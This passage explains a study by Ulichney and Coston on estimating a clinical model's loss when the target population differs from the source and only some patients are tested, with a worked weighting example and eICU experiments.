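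The two corrections can shift an estimate in opposite directions, so making only one of them may be worse than making neither. Suppose 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients carry the blood marker, and source doctors test 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else. Of 10,000 source patients, the doctors test 800 carriers and 1,800 others. The table shows how each correction changes the estimated Brier score of the correct marker model.

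| Correction | Weight of a carrier | Weight of anyone else | Carriers' share after weighting | Estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 31% | 0.037 |
| Shift only | 3 | 0.78 | 63% | 0.065 |
| Testing only | 1.25 | 5 | 10% | 0.019 |
| Both | 3.75 | 3.89 | 30% | 0.036 |

The true score in the target is 0.036. The uncorrected estimate is almost right because the doctors happened to test carriers and non-carriers in nearly the same proportions as in the target.

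In other cases the two factors reinforce each other. If a type of patient is ten times as common in the target and doctors test only a tenth of them in the source, each tested one gets a weight of 100. To reduce the resulting random error, Ulichney and Coston apply the weights to a model's errors, as Lam and colleagues do when estimating an average such as prevalence. Here the model, μ(X), predicts the loss:

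estimate = average of μ(X) over target patients + weighted average of [loss − μ(X)] over tested source patients.

The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in μ and in the weights. If μ and the weights are each wrong by about 10%, the estimate is wrong by only about 1%. The analyst can therefore estimate both with flexible machine-learning models, provided that the models are fitted on different patients from those in the final average.

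The researchers tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. One hospital with typical patients was the source, and three hospitals with a different mix of ages or ethnic groups were the targets. The patients' features were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes and the testing so that they would know the true loss. About 30% of source patients had labels, and the researchers varied how strongly testing depended on the features.

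The joint method had the least bias at all three target hospitals. A method that corrected only for the shift overestimated the loss, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on the features. A method that corrected only for selective testing was roughly unbiased where the target patients resembled the source patients, but biased at the other hospitals. Multiplying the two weights without the model μ also gave biased estimates.

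The advantage was smaller for total error, which includes random error. The shift-only method did about as well as the joint method at one hospital, and the testing-only method did about as well as the joint method at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. There were only 20 repetitions for each strength of selection.

In separate simulations, Ulichney and Coston violated the assumptions one at a time. The joint method still performed fairly well when some kinds of patient had no labels or were much more common in the target population. Its bias grew when a hidden variable affected both testing and outcomes, or when the same features corresponded to different risks in the two populations. None of the other methods compared avoided these problems.

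They also applied the methods to real outcomes that the records contain only if a doctor ordered the test, such as a high level of troponin, a marker of heart damage. For a high level of BNP, a sign of strain on the heart, the testing-only method gave a much lower loss than the joint method at two of the three target hospitals. The true loss is unknown, because the untested patients have no results. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because a doctor may order a troponin test for chest pain, which was not among the features. Those covered demographics, admission details and the type of intensive care unit.
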